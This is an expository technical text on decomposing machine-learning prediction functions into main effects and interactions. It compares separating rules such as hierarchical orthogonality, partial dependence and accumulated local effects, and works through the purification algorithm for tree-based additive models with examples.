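For two inputs, the requirement is that their maximal correlation be below 1. For a Gaussian pair, the maximal correlation is $|r|$, so the decomposition of the product is unique for every $r$ strictly between −1 and 1. The condition also holds for some distributions whose support is not a box. If $X_1$ is the smaller and $X_2$ the larger of two independent uniform draws, half of the square is empty, but the maximal correlation is 0.5.

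The matrix condition becomes demanding as the number of inputs grows, although the paper describes its assumptions as reasonable. For three Gaussian inputs with the same positive correlation $r$ between every pair, the matrix, with the rows for single inputs and pairs taken together, is positive definite only when $r$ is below one third. With ten such inputs, the part of the matrix for single inputs already has the eigenvalue $1-9r$, so the condition fails by the time $r$ reaches about 0.11. The theorem then gives no guarantee, even though the data are not degenerate. Truncating the Gaussian distributions at some large value gives a bounded density on a box, so the theorem of Stone and Hooker can be used instead. This may not help with a finite sample, which can have gaps where the underlying distribution has none.

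Il Idrissi and colleagues describe the components using oblique projections. $X_1$ and $X_2$ can be drawn as two arrows of length 1, with the cosine of the angle between them equal to their correlation. For $r = 0.5$ the angle is 60 degrees. The function $X_1+X_2$ is the diagonal of the parallelogram that the arrows span. A conditional expectation is an orthogonal projection, which drops a perpendicular from the tip of the diagonal to the line through $X_1$. The perpendicular meets that line at 1.5, the inflated coefficient from the formula for independent inputs. An oblique projection instead follows a line parallel to the arrow $X_2$, which meets the line through $X_1$ at 1.

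The alternating sum survives in this form. If $M_T[f]$ denotes the oblique projection of $f$ onto the functions of $X_T$, then

$$f_S = \sum_{T\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, M_T[f].$$

Il Idrissi and colleagues prove that replacing $M_T[f]$ with the conditional expectation $E[f \mid X_T]$ gives the right components in general only if the inputs are independent. The choice of directions is still a convention, and a different choice would give a different decomposition. Hierarchical orthogonality sets the directions by making each component perpendicular to every function of a proper subset of its inputs.

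In practice, oblique projections are much harder to estimate than conditional expectations. A conditional expectation is the function of the known inputs with the smallest squared error, so any regression method can approximate it from data. In 2023, Il Idrissi and colleagues had no comparable method for oblique projections and named estimation as the main obstacle to using their indices. Among other remedies, they suggested finding explicit bases for the spaces that contain the components. Ferrere and colleagues have since done this for continuous inputs on a box.

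## Choosing the output scale, the reference distribution and the separating rule

Before computing the components, an analyst has to choose which number the prediction function returns (a probability or its logarithm, for example), which distribution of inputs to average over, and which rule to use for separating main effects from interactions. These choices determine the components, so two analysts who choose differently will get different results from the same model, even if neither has made a mistake.

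### The output scale

For positive inputs, the product $x_1x_2$ contains an interaction, but its logarithm does not, because $\log(x_1x_2) = \log x_1 + \log x_2$. The two functions rank all inputs in the same order, so changing only the output scale can add or remove an interaction.

Lengerich and colleagues blended the two functions to see how the interaction appears. They drew both inputs uniformly between 0 and 1 and decomposed

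$$(1-\lambda)\log(x_1x_2) + \lambda\, x_1x_2$$

for values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. At $\lambda = 0$, the main effects were logarithmic curves and the interaction was zero. As $\lambda$ grew, the main effects straightened into lines and an interaction appeared, with the same shape at every $\lambda$ above zero and increasing strength. We can check this by hand. The decomposition of a sum is the sum of the decompositions, so the interaction is $\lambda(x_1-\frac12)(x_2-\frac12)$. Its share of the variance is only 0.3% at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 5% at $\lambda = 0.9$, then reaches 14% at $\lambda = 1$. The share stays small for so long because the logarithm varies much more than the product.

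For classifiers, the output scale is usually either the probability $p$ or the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. Suppose a model gives patients with neither of two risk factors a 1% risk, or odds of 1 to 99, and multiplies the odds by 11 for each factor. One factor gives odds of 11 to 99, or 10%, and both give 121 to 99, or 55%. In log-odds, each factor adds $\log 11$, about 2.4, whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction. In probabilities, a factor adds 9 percentage points on its own and 45 points if the other is present. If all four combinations are equally common, the probability splits into a constant of 19%, main effects of ±13.5 points and an interaction of ±9 points. The interaction accounts for 18% of the variance.

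Logistic regressions and boosted-tree classifiers add up their terms in log-odds, so a decomposition on that scale stays close to the model's structure. It also leaves out interactions that arise only because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. Bénard handles boosted classifiers this way, and *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) plots the log-odds of a model that predicts high incomes. Probabilities are better for anyone who must plan for the consequences. Among 1,000 patients with both risk factors, the model predicts 550 cases, whereas adding the two separate increases to the baseline gives only 190.

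The analyst has to choose the output scale before computing the decomposition, because the components cannot be converted to another scale afterwards. For example, probability is a nonlinear function of the total log-odds, so applying that function to each log-odds component separately does not give parts that add up to the probability.

Some interactions remain under every change of scale that preserves the order of the predictions. In exclusive or, switching on the first bit raises the output if the second is 0 and lowers it if the second is 1. Any order-preserving change of scale keeps this reversal, which an additive function cannot have. An analyst who finds this kind of interaction in log-odds will therefore also find it in the probabilities.

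### The reference distribution

Suppose a model returns 1 for patients who have both of two conditions and 0 for everyone else, so it is again the logical AND. In the training data, 10% of patients have each condition and 8% have both. A hospital wants to use the model in a specialist clinic, where 50% of patients have each condition and 40% have both. The table gives the decomposition under four reference distributions, with hierarchical orthogonality as the separating rule.

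| Reference distribution | Patients with neither, one, both | Main effect: rise from having a condition | Interaction's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25%, 50%, 25% | 0.50 | 33% |
| Product of the marginals | 81%, 18%, 1% | 0.10 | 82% |
| Joint distribution of the training data | 88%, 4%, 8% | 0.45 | 12% |
| Clinic's patients | 40%, 20%, 40% | 0.50 | 17% |

A uniform distribution gives every combination of input values the same weight. It needs no data and suits designed experiments and simulators, where the analyst sets the inputs. For continuous inputs, the result depends on the range the analyst picks, and rare values count as much as common ones.

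The product of the marginals keeps each input's own distribution but makes the inputs independent. The alternating sum of averages then gives the right components, and their variances sum to the variance of the output. In the example, each condition alone appears to have little effect, because under independence a patient with one condition has only a 10% chance of having the other. In the training data that chance is 80%, and the main effect is more than four times as large.

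Lengerich and colleagues argue that a model should be interpreted using the true distribution of the data. That distribution is seldom known, so they tried three simple estimates of it for functions that are constant within cells: equal weights, the observed frequencies, and a mixture of the two that gives some weight to empty cells. On real datasets, the choice of estimate changed the effects, sometimes dramatically.

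The people in the training data may also differ from the clinic's patients. If the hospital wants to know what drives predictions in its clinic, it should average over those patients. It doesn't need to retrain the model, since the prediction function is the same in all four rows.

### Averaging over inputs that never occur

When inputs are dependent, both the uniform distribution and the product of the marginals give weight to combinations that are rare or impossible. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the example of a model that uses sex and pregnancy status. An analyst who varies the two independently will evaluate the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) points out that shuffling values within a dataset's columns can produce retired children.

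A model also returns a number for such cases, but the training data barely constrain it. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 200 points whose outcome was $x_1$ plus a little noise. A second input, $x_2$, had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. The forests learned to ignore $x_2$ where there were data, but not in the empty corners, where one input is large and the other small. In such a corner, a tree extends the prediction from a neighbouring region that contains data. Depending on the tree's splits, that region has similar values of either $x_1$ or $x_2$, so the average over many trees depends on both inputs.

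A larger simulation used an outcome generated from a linear formula with ten inputs. It measured permutation importance, the increase in a model's error after shuffling one input's column. At a correlation of 0.9 between $x_1$ and $x_2$, random forests and neural networks ranked both above three other inputs with the same coefficient, and often above one whose coefficient was 20% larger. Linear regression kept the correct order. The distortion therefore requires both dependent inputs and a flexible model, a combination that is common in practice. More data reduced the distortion at high correlations, but 5,000 observations did not remove it.

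Apley demonstrated the effect on curves. The two inputs lay close to the line $x_1 = x_2$, and the outcome was $x_1 + x_2^2$ plus noise. In each of 50 runs, Apley trained a neural network on 200 new observations. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed, with a cross-validated $R^2$ between 0.965 and 0.975. Yet in many runs, the curves obtained by averaging over all values of the other input were too inaccurate to be useful. Test accuracy does not reveal these errors, because the test data miss the same corners of the input space as the training data.

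Dependence among the inputs does not always matter this much. Apley fitted a boosted-tree model of income to 12 inputs from 30,162 people and found that curves averaged over all combinations of inputs were nearly identical to curves that stay close to the data.

### Rules for separating the parts

Hierarchical orthogonality is one of several rules in use. The rules below give the same main effects and interactions when inputs are independent, but they differ when inputs are dependent.

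Interventional averages set the inputs in $S$ to chosen values and draw the others regardless of them:

$$\mathrm{PD}_S(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_{S^c})].$$

Here $S^c$ contains the inputs outside $S$. A plot of this average for one or two inputs is a partial dependence plot. To estimate the average at $x_1 = 3$, the analyst sets $x_1$ to 3 in every row of the data and averages the predictions. To get a decomposition, the analyst then subtracts the averages for smaller sets, as in the formula for independent inputs.

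Observational averages use $E[f \mid X_S = x_S]$ instead. To estimate one at $x_1 = 3$, the analyst averages the predictions for only those rows where $x_1$ is about 3. This avoids unrealistic inputs, but the average also reflects whatever else is typical of those rows.

Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley introduced, average changes in the prediction rather than predictions. For a smooth function, the main effect of $x_1$ is

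$$\int_{z_0}^{x_1} E\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(X)\,\Big|\,X_1 = z\right]dz \;-\; \text{constant},$$

where $z_0$ is near the lowest observed value and the constant makes the mean zero. In practice, the analyst divides the range of $x_1$ into short intervals. For each row in an interval, the model makes two predictions, one with $x_1$ at each end of the interval and all other inputs unchanged. The average difference is the local effect, and adding up the local effects from left to right gives the curve. For $x_1 + x_2^2$, the term $x_2^2$ is the same in both predictions and cancels, so the curve is a straight line at any correlation.

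ALE is also fast to compute. An ALE main effect requires two predictions per row, however fine the intervals, whereas partial dependence requires one per row for every point on the curve. For the income model, one two-input plot took 15 seconds with ALE and 35 minutes with partial dependence, even though partial dependence used a coarser grid.

### The rules applied to a product

For $f = x_1x_2$ with standard Gaussian inputs and correlation 0.5, hierarchical orthogonality gives each input the main effect $0.4(x^2-1)$, as derived earlier. For partial dependence, we fix $x_1$ and average $f$ over $X_2$. Because $X_2$ has mean zero, the result is zero for every $x_1$, and the main effect is a constant. Bénard subtracts the overall mean of 0.5 and reports −0.5, while centring the curve gives 0. The observational average of $f$ given $x_1$ is $0.5x_1^2$, and subtracting the overall mean leaves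 $0.5(x_1^2-1)$.

ALE averages the slope of $f$ in $x_1$, which is $x_2$, over the distribution of $X_2$ given $X_1 = z$, and this average is $0.5z$. Integrating over $z$ up to $x_1$ gives $0.25x_1^2$ plus a constant, and centring gives $0.25(x_1^2-1)$. Apley prints $\rho(x_1^2-1)$ for correlation $\rho$, which is twice what the definition implies.

| Rule | Main effect of each input | Constant + main effects + interaction at (2, 2) | Interaction's variance, relative to that of $f$ |
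|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical orthogonality | $0.4(x^2-1)$ | 0.5 + 1.2 + 1.2 + 1.1 | 36% |
| Interventional averages | 0 | 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 3.5 | 100% |
| Observational averages | $0.5(x^2-1)$ | 0.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 | 40% |
| Accumulated local effects | $0.25(x^2-1)$ | 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 2 | 45% |

Hierarchical orthogonality leaves the smallest interaction because its main effects are the best approximation of $f$ by a sum of one-input functions. The differences are easiest to understand as the correlation approaches 1 and the product approaches $x^2$. Hierarchical orthogonality and ALE each assign about half of the square to each input. Observational averages assign the whole square to each input, so the interaction must cancel the excess. Partial dependence still gives each input a flat line.

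Apley doubts that main effects mean much when the inputs are dependent and interact strongly, and calls the choice between the flat line and the curve largely academic. That is fair advice for a reader who can also look at the two-input plot, but it does not help someone who wants to rank inputs or decide which interactions to drop.

### Whether the interactions are pure

Partial dependence can produce an "interaction" between two inputs that depends on only one of them. *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function* (Iwasawa and Matsumori, 2024) uses the example $x_1x_2x_3$, where all inputs have mean zero, $X_1X_2$ averages 1, and $X_3$ is independent of the other two. The average prediction is $x_3$ when only $x_3$ is fixed, but zero when $x_1$ and $x_3$ are both fixed, because $X_2$ has mean zero. Subtracting the main effect of $x_3$ therefore leaves $-x_3$ as the "interaction"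 of $x_1$ and $x_3$.

This happens because partial dependence keeps the association between $X_1$ and $X_2$ while averaging over both, but breaks it when $x_1$ is fixed. Using the product of the marginals for every average removes the problem and makes $x_1x_2x_3$ a pure three-input interaction. Iwasawa and Matsumori instead propose removing from each two-input average its own partial dependence on each input.

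ALE's interactions contain no further main effects as measured by ALE, but they are not pure in the sense of hierarchical orthogonality. In the example above, the ALE interaction is $x_1x_2 - 0.25(x_1^2+x_2^2)$. Its average given $x_1$ is $0.19(x_1^2-1)$ rather than zero, so main effects could still reproduce part of it.

Iwasawa and Matsumori also list the properties that they think every decomposition should have. For example, an input that the function ignores should get no component, and decomposing a component again should return it unchanged. They show that ALE has these properties. They reject Hooker's decomposition because it may not return $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the main effects of $x_1 + x_2$, but this objection is mistaken. The argument they cite, which Apley also makes, applies to decompositions whose main effects must be uncorrelated with each other. Hooker's decomposition uses hierarchical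 orthogonality, which doesn't require this, so it recovers both main effects whenever the components are uniquely determined.

### Keeping only the components that people can read

Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, present an R package for Maximum Interpretation Decomposition (MID), which limits the number of inputs per component from the start. MID of order $m$ uses only components of up to $m$ inputs and chooses the ones that minimise

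$$E\Big[\Big(f(X) - \sum_{|S|\leq m} f_S(X_S)\Big)^2\Big],$$

subject to hierarchical orthogonality. If several solutions fit equally well, MID takes the one whose components have the smallest total mean square. For the Gaussian product, order 1 gives $0.4(x^2-1)$ for each input, the same as the full decomposition.

With more inputs, the limit on order can change the components that remain. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1, and $X_3$ equals their product 90% of the time and the negative of that product otherwise. If the model is $X_1X_2$, the full decomposition consists of the interaction alone. MID of order 1 excludes interactions and returns the main effect $0.8X_3$, which reproduces 64% of the variance, so the only input that appears to matter is one the model never uses. MID of order 2 correctly returns the interaction. If a component changes greatly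 when the analyst raises the order, it may have been substituting for a term that the lower order excluded.

| Rule | Can an ignored input receive a component? | Does the rule rely on unrealistic inputs? | Are interactions pure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical orthogonality (joint distribution) | No, if the decomposition is unique | No | Yes |
| Interventional averages | No | Yes | Not in general |
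| Observational averages | Yes | No | No |
| Accumulated local effects | No | Only near the data, if the steps are short | Only as measured by ALE |
| Maximum Interpretation Decomposition | Yes, if the order is too low or inputs duplicate each other | No | Yes, those it keeps |

If an input has only two values, the only step ALE can take is from one value to the other. For example, changing a patient's sex while leaving pregnancy status alone produces the same impossible cases as before.

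### Explaining the model or the model with its data

Asashiba and colleagues call a method pragmatically stable if it gives the same decomposition for any two functions that agree on all inputs that can occur. Partial dependence fails this test because it also uses the functions' values at input combinations that never occur, where the two may differ. When they repeated Apley's neural-network simulation, the MID curves stayed close to the ALE curves and to the true function in all 50 trials, while the partial dependence curves diverged.

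Pragmatic stability conflicts with another reasonable requirement, that an input the model ignores should get no effect. Suppose a dataset contains the same temperature twice, as $X_1$ and $X_2$, and one model returns $X_1$ while another returns $X_2$. The models agree on every possible row, so a stable method must decompose them identically, but a method that assigns no effect to ignored inputs must decompose them differently, so no method can meet both requirements in this case. Partial dependence assigns the effect only to the column the model uses, while MID's tie-break assigns half to each column. Hierarchical orthogonality satisfies both requirements only because the conditions for its uniqueness exclude duplicated inputs.

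The disagreement about which demand matters more has mostly concerned attribution scores, which are built from the same averages. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that using conditional averages confuses association with causation, and they recommend interventional averages for almost every purpose. On this view, a model is a mechanism, so an input it never uses cannot have contributed to its output. Aas, Jullum and Løland favored conditional averages for applications in risk management because interventional averages evaluate the model where there are no data and can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated inputs.

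Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and observational scores depends on the application. To illustrate the case where the model itself is of interest, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on peer-to-peer loans. They ranked each applicant's inputs by their scores and set up to ten of them, one after another, to their average values. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted log-odds of default far more than following the observational one. However, the test almost guarantees this result, because in a linear model the interventional score of an input is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how much setting the input to its mean lowers the log-odds. Real applicants may also be unable to change one characteristic while all the others stay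 the same.

To study the case where the data are of interest, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the rest. Observational scores identified more of the 40 genes at each position in the ranking than interventional scores did, because they also gave credit to correlated genes that the Lasso had dropped. But interventional scores improved when the researchers replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated inputs. The experiment therefore supports not relying on a sparse model when looking for causes more strongly than it supports using observational averages.

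Credit for unused inputs can be informative. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality in a health survey of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Observational scores still gave body mass index some importance because it is correlated with inputs such as waist circumference. This is wrong as a description of the model's code. But if the omitted input were a protected characteristic, the same credit could reveal that the model's predictions are related to it through other inputs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis can also detect this.

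Bénard proves that, for decision trees, hierarchical orthogonality and interventional averages leave exactly the same inputs without a component, but hierarchical orthogonality takes its weights from the actual distribution. This makes it a good default. Someone who wants to explain the formula alone still has reason to object, because the main effects of $x_1x_2$ change with the correlation between the inputs, and the components contain almost no information about the model's behaviour in regions without data.

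### Choosing for a purpose

Debugging should cover every input that could reach the model, including data-entry errors and unusual cases. Interventional averages suit this purpose, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also concludes. They can be taken over a uniform distribution on the permitted ranges or over the product of the marginals. A strange curve is easier to trace to its source on the scale where the model adds its terms, such as log-odds. The analyst also wants to see the predictions in regions without data. An average can hide these, so it helps to plot the model's output there directly.

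An audit of a population should use the joint distribution of the people to whom the model will apply as its reference, even if the training data are more plentiful. Hierarchical orthogonality keeps each input's main effect from including the effects of correlated inputs. Probabilities are more useful than log-odds if the question is how many people a decision will affect. An auditor who suspects that the model reproduces a protected characteristic through other inputs should examine the observational average for that characteristic separately, because the other rules will correctly assign no effect to a characteristic the model does not use.

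Learning about the data requires an accurate model and a separating rule that does not depend on how the model extrapolates. Hierarchical orthogonality under the joint distribution and ALE both qualify, and ALE is easier to compute. Observational averages can help list candidates for further study when many inputs carry the same information, as in the gene example. Decomposing a second, equally accurate model of a different type is a useful check, because a curve that appears in only one model reflects that model rather than the data. A curve that appears in both still describes only an association, so changing the input in the real world may have a different effect.

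## Purifying a model that is a sum of lookup tables

When a model is a sum of lookup tables, finding its components takes little more than averaging rows and columns. Each table lists one number for each bin of an input, or for each combination of bins of several inputs, and the model adds up the numbers that apply. A trained model's tables usually need correcting because training often leaves part of a main effect in a pair table.

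Many models built from decision trees are sums of lookup tables. Suppose a tree splits patients by age, then the older ones by blood pressure and the younger ones by weight. Its output is a table in age and blood pressure for older patients, and a table in age and weight for younger ones. A boosted model may contain thousands of such trees, but their tables for the same pair of inputs add up to a single table, whose bin edges are all the thresholds that the trees use. GA2M, a boosted model made of one-input and two-input functions, and its open-source version, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), store their tables in this form from the start.

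### Moving the means

Lengerich and colleagues call their purification algorithm mass-moving. It needs the tables and a weight for each cell, which is the probability of that combination of values under the reference distribution. For a pair table, the steps are:

1. Compute the weighted mean of each row. Subtract it from every cell in the row and add it to the main effect of the row's input at that value.
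2. Do the same with the columns and the main effect of the other input.
3. Repeat both steps until all row and column means are zero.

If $T_{ij}$ is the number in row $i$ and column $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is its weight, the mean in the first step is

$$m_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}T_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}.$$

The paper calls this a weighted mean, but its formula omits the denominator, the sum of the weights. Code that follows the printed formula will move too little at each step, and far too little for a rare row.

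No prediction changes, because each prediction uses exactly one cell of the pair table and one entry of each main effect. For an input in row $i$, the cell is lower by $m_i$ and the row feature's main-effect entry is higher by $m_i$, so the sum is the same. Inputs in other rows use none of the altered entries.

After purifying the pair tables, the algorithm subtracts the weighted mean of each main effect and adds it to the constant. If the model also has tables for triples, the algorithm starts with those, averaging over one input at a time and moving each mean into the table for the remaining two. The triples must come first because purifying them adds numbers to the pair tables, so a pair table that was already pure would no longer be pure.

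Each table can be purified on its own, even when the inputs are correlated and their main effects appear in each other's equations. This works because the decomposition of a function of two inputs involves only those two inputs, and the components of different tables add up. Purifying a model with 45 pair tables therefore means solving 45 small problems instead of one large one. For the same reason, Lengerich and colleagues note, many models trained on resampled data can be purified before or after averaging with the same result. Reordering an input's categories doesn't change the result either.

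### AND with dependent bits, step by step

We can test purification on a small example whose components we already know, the logical AND of two bits that agree 80% of the time. The weights are 0.4 for each equal combination and 0.1 for each unequal one. We start with the whole function in the interaction table and zeros in the main effects. $X_1$ determines the table's row and $X_2$ its column.

| After | Effect of $X_1$ at 0 and 1 | Effect of $X_2$ at 0 and 1 | Interaction at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) |
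|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Rows, pass 1 | 0, 0.8 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, −0.8, 0.2 |
| Columns, pass 1 | 0, 0.8 | −0.16, +0.16 | 0.16, −0.16, −0.64, 0.04 |
| Rows, pass 2 | 0.096, 0.704 | −0.16, +0.16 | 0.064, −0.256, −0.544, 0.136 |
| Columns, pass 2 | 0.096, 0.704 | −0.218, +0.218 | 0.122, −0.314, −0.486, 0.078 |
| Limit | 0.15, 0.65 | −0.25, +0.25 | 0.1, −0.4, −0.4, 0.1 |

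In the row where $X_1 = 1$, the cell with the 1 has weight 0.4 and the other has weight 0.1, so the mean is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Subtracting it leaves 0.2 in the first cell and −0.8 in the other. The column means are now −0.16 and +0.16, and removing them changes the row means to +0.096 and −0.096. Each half pass leaves means 0.6 times as large as the last, which is the correlation between the bits.

In the limit, the effect of $X_1$ still has a mean of 0.4. Moving this mean into the constant leaves main effects of ±0.25 and gives the decomposition found earlier, in which the interaction accounts for one sixth of the variance.

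If the bits are independent, all four weights are 0.25 and the first row step moves only 0.5. The column step then moves −0.25 and +0.25, leaving an interaction of ±0.25. This interaction accounts for one third of the variance. Its row and column means are all zero, so the algorithm stops after one pass.

The means in the dependent example shrink by a constant factor, so they never reach exactly zero. The published pseudocode repeats the loop until every mean equals zero, so a program needs a tolerance or some other stopping rule. Lengerich and colleagues describe the algorithm as exact, which is true of the limit it converges to.

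### How many passes it takes

One pass is enough when the two inputs are independent. After the row step, every row mean is zero, so the mean of the whole table is also zero. The column step then changes each row's mean by an average of the column means, weighted by how often each column occurs in that row. Under independence those frequencies are the same in every row, so this average is the mean of the whole table, which is zero, and the rows stay pure. Theorem 1 of Lengerich and colleagues covers weights that are constant along each row or along each column, which includes uniform weights.

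According to the paper's Theorem 2, purification converges quickly for dependent inputs under any weights. The theorem implies that the unpurified mass, a weighted sum of the absolute row and column means, at least halves with each iteration. The paper counts a row step and a column step as separate iterations, but the last line of the proof gives a halving only after both. The bound is wrong for strongly correlated inputs whether an iteration means one step or both.

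A 2 × 2 table is enough to check this (the calculation is not in the paper). The two diagonal cells have weight 0.475 each and the other two 0.025 each, so the inputs have correlation 0.9. The table's values are +1 in the first column and −1 in the second, so it contains only a column effect. A correct purification would move all of that effect into the column input's main effect and none into the row input's.

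The row step comes first. In the first row, the +1 has 95% of the weight and the −1 has 5%, so the mean is 0.9. The second row's mean is −0.9. Subtracting the row means leaves 0.1 and −1.9 in the first row, and 1.9 and −0.1 in the second. The column means are now ±0.19. Subtracting them leaves row means of ±0.171, and subtracting those leaves column means of ±0.154. The remaining means shrink by a factor of 0.9 per half pass, or 0.81 per full pass. If they halved with every full pass, the second set of column means would be at most 0.095 in magnitude.

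In any 2 × 2 table, the convergence factor per full pass is the squared correlation, so the bound in the proof fails once the squared correlation exceeds one half, at a correlation of about 0.71. The proof goes wrong where it replaces a sum over all rows but one with a sum over all rows and treats the result as an upper bound. The full sum is the mean of the whole table, which the proof has already set to zero, so this step would imply that every table converges in a single pass.

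Subtracting the row means projects a table orthogonally onto the set of tables whose row means are zero, and subtracting the column means does the same for the set whose column means are zero. John von Neumann proved that alternating between two such projections always converges to a point in both sets, which here is the pure interaction. *The rate of convergence in the method of alternating projections* (Badea, Grivaux and Müller, 2010) gives the exact speed, which earlier authors had established. After $n$ full passes, the largest possible error is $c^{2n-1}$ times the size of the starting table, where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the two sets. For a pair table with no empty cells, $c$ is the maximal correlation between the two inputs, which in the 2 × 2 case is the absolute correlation.

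| Maximal correlation | Factor per full pass | Full passes to shrink the remaining means 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 33 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 344 |

Even 344 passes over a small table take a computer very little time, but stopping too early can leave large errors. In the 2 × 2 test, the first row step removes 90% of the unpurified mass by the paper's measure, yet leaves both main effects wrong. The row input has an effect of ±0.9 that should be zero, and the column input has no effect when it should have one of size 1. After ten full passes, the row input still has an effect of about 0.14, and the column input's effect is 0.88 instead of 1.

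Lengerich and colleagues also measured convergence in simulations. They filled square tables with random numbers, using 2, 25 or 100 bins per input and either uniform or random weights. Almost all of the mass moved in the first iteration in every case. But drawing each cell's weight at random makes the two inputs nearly independent in a large table. If the weights are the absolute values of normal draws, the maximal correlation in a 100 × 100 table is only about 0.15, so each pass removes about 98% of what is left. Strongly dependent inputs, such as height and weight or two measurements of the same organ, would be a harder test.

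Tables with three or more inputs need projections in three or more directions. The procedure still converges, but Badea and colleagues point out that the angles between pairs of sets no longer determine the speed. Monitoring the result is therefore better than calculating the number of passes in advance.

*Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) applies the same algorithm to boosted trees and stops when the table changes by less than a threshold between two iterations. When convergence is slow, this can stop the algorithm too early. At a correlation of 0.99, the remaining changes add up to about 49 times the last one, so a threshold of 0.001 could leave an error of nearly 0.05.

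### Fitting the main effects by regression

The pure interaction in this limit is also what remains after subtracting the sum of a row effect and a column effect that fits the table with the smallest weighted squared error. For the dependent AND, the fitted values are −0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, and subtracting them from 0, 0, 0 and 1 gives the interaction values above. Statisticians have long computed such fits for two-way tables with unequal numbers of observations per cell. *Matrix Completion and Low-Rank SVD via Fast Alternating Least Squares* (2014) identifies the alternating adjustment of row and column means with the Gauss-Seidel method, which solves simultaneous equations one at a time, always using the latest values. When the inputs are strongly correlated, an analyst can instead solve the equations directly, because even with 100 bins per input there are only about 200 unknowns.

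*Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (2022) also purifies by regression, but in a slightly different form. It computes the interaction's output for each training example, fits a smooth curve in each of the two inputs to these outputs, then subtracts the curves from the interaction and adds them to the main effects. This needs neither bins nor an explicit table of weights, because the training examples supply the weights. However, it removes only what the curves can represent, so they will miss part of any sharp step that depends on one input, which trees often produce. Giving each row and column its own coefficient avoids this and reproduces the limit of mass-moving.

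### Purified effects in trained models

How much purification matters depends on how the model was trained. Lengerich and colleagues compared two kinds of additive models with pairwise interactions. XGB2 consists of boosted trees with at most two levels of splits, trained with the XGBoost library, and nothing in its training favours main effects over interactions. GA2M fits the main effects first, then fits the interactions to the remaining error. For comparison, Lengerich and colleagues also trained versions without interactions, called XGB and GAM.

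One experiment used data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016. The data include risk scores from COMPAS, a system courts use in bail decisions to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The researchers trained models to predict actual reoffending and the COMPAS score from inputs such as age group, race, sex and whether the charge was a misdemeanour. They then purified the interactions using uniform weights, empirical frequencies, and Laplace weights, which mix the first two.

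Purification changed the main effects substantially, and their sizes depended heavily on the choice of weights. It is unclear whether the choice of weights also changed any signs, because the paper says in one sentence that it occasionally did and in another that it did not. An auditor who reads a bar for race as evidence of bias would need to know whether its sign depends on the weights. Purified XGB2 agreed with GAM and GA2M on the signs of many main effects for which XGB had the opposite sign. This is weaker evidence for purification than it seems, because XGB has no interactions to purify. Its opposite signs must have another cause, possibly that its effects were not centred. If an uncentred yes-or-no input contributes 0.5 for "no" and 0.2 for "yes", the bar for "yes" is positive even though "yes" lowers the prediction relative to "no".

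The second dataset covers California housing districts in the 1990 census, and the task is to predict the median house price. In the unpurified XGB2 model, the interaction between latitude and longitude had its highest values in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this pattern, which Lengerich and colleagues trace to the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas. Both cities are on the coast, and high values at Los Angeles's latitude and San Francisco's longitude combine at a point in the ocean. Purification changed only how the predictions are divided among the latitude, longitude and interaction tables, so the model's predictions for locations in the ocean are the same as before.

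The rate of convergence also matters for the California data. The state runs from northwest to southeast, so latitude and longitude are strongly correlated, and one or two passes may leave much of the main effects in the interaction table.

The third experiment used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, to predict death during the hospital stay. For age, purification did not visibly change the GA2M curve, and the choice of weights hardly mattered. Purification did change the XGB2 curve, by amounts that depended on the weights. The differences were larger for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, because this input was involved in many interactions. Even in GA2M, its main effect changed significantly, and the shape of the curve near a level of 50 depended on the weights. Fitting main effects first, as GA2M does, therefore reduces the problem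 but does not eliminate it.

Some of the purified curves were also more jagged than the originals. Purification cannot add anything to a model, so the jaggedness must already have been in the interaction tables. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that tree-based models tend to estimate noisy interactions and that smoothing these could improve accuracy. In preliminary work, simplifying the main effects modestly improved accuracy on test data in some cases. Empirical weights may contribute to the jaggedness, because if only one cell in a row contains any patients, the row mean equals that cell's value, and the whole value, including its noise, moves into the main effect.

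### Five simulated genetic effects

Purification can also change the interpretation of experiments on simulated data. In 2016, Wright, Ziegler and König used data generated from five formulas to test whether random forests can find interactions between genetic variants. Their results suggested that forests do this poorly. Lengerich and colleagues purified the five formulas, treating each variant as present or absent and giving all four combinations equal weight. The table lists the pure main effects, measured as the rise in the outcome when a variant is present, and the interaction's resulting share of the variance.

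| Name of the formula | Formula | Rise from variant 1, variant 2 | Interaction's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction only | $x_1x_2$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 33% |
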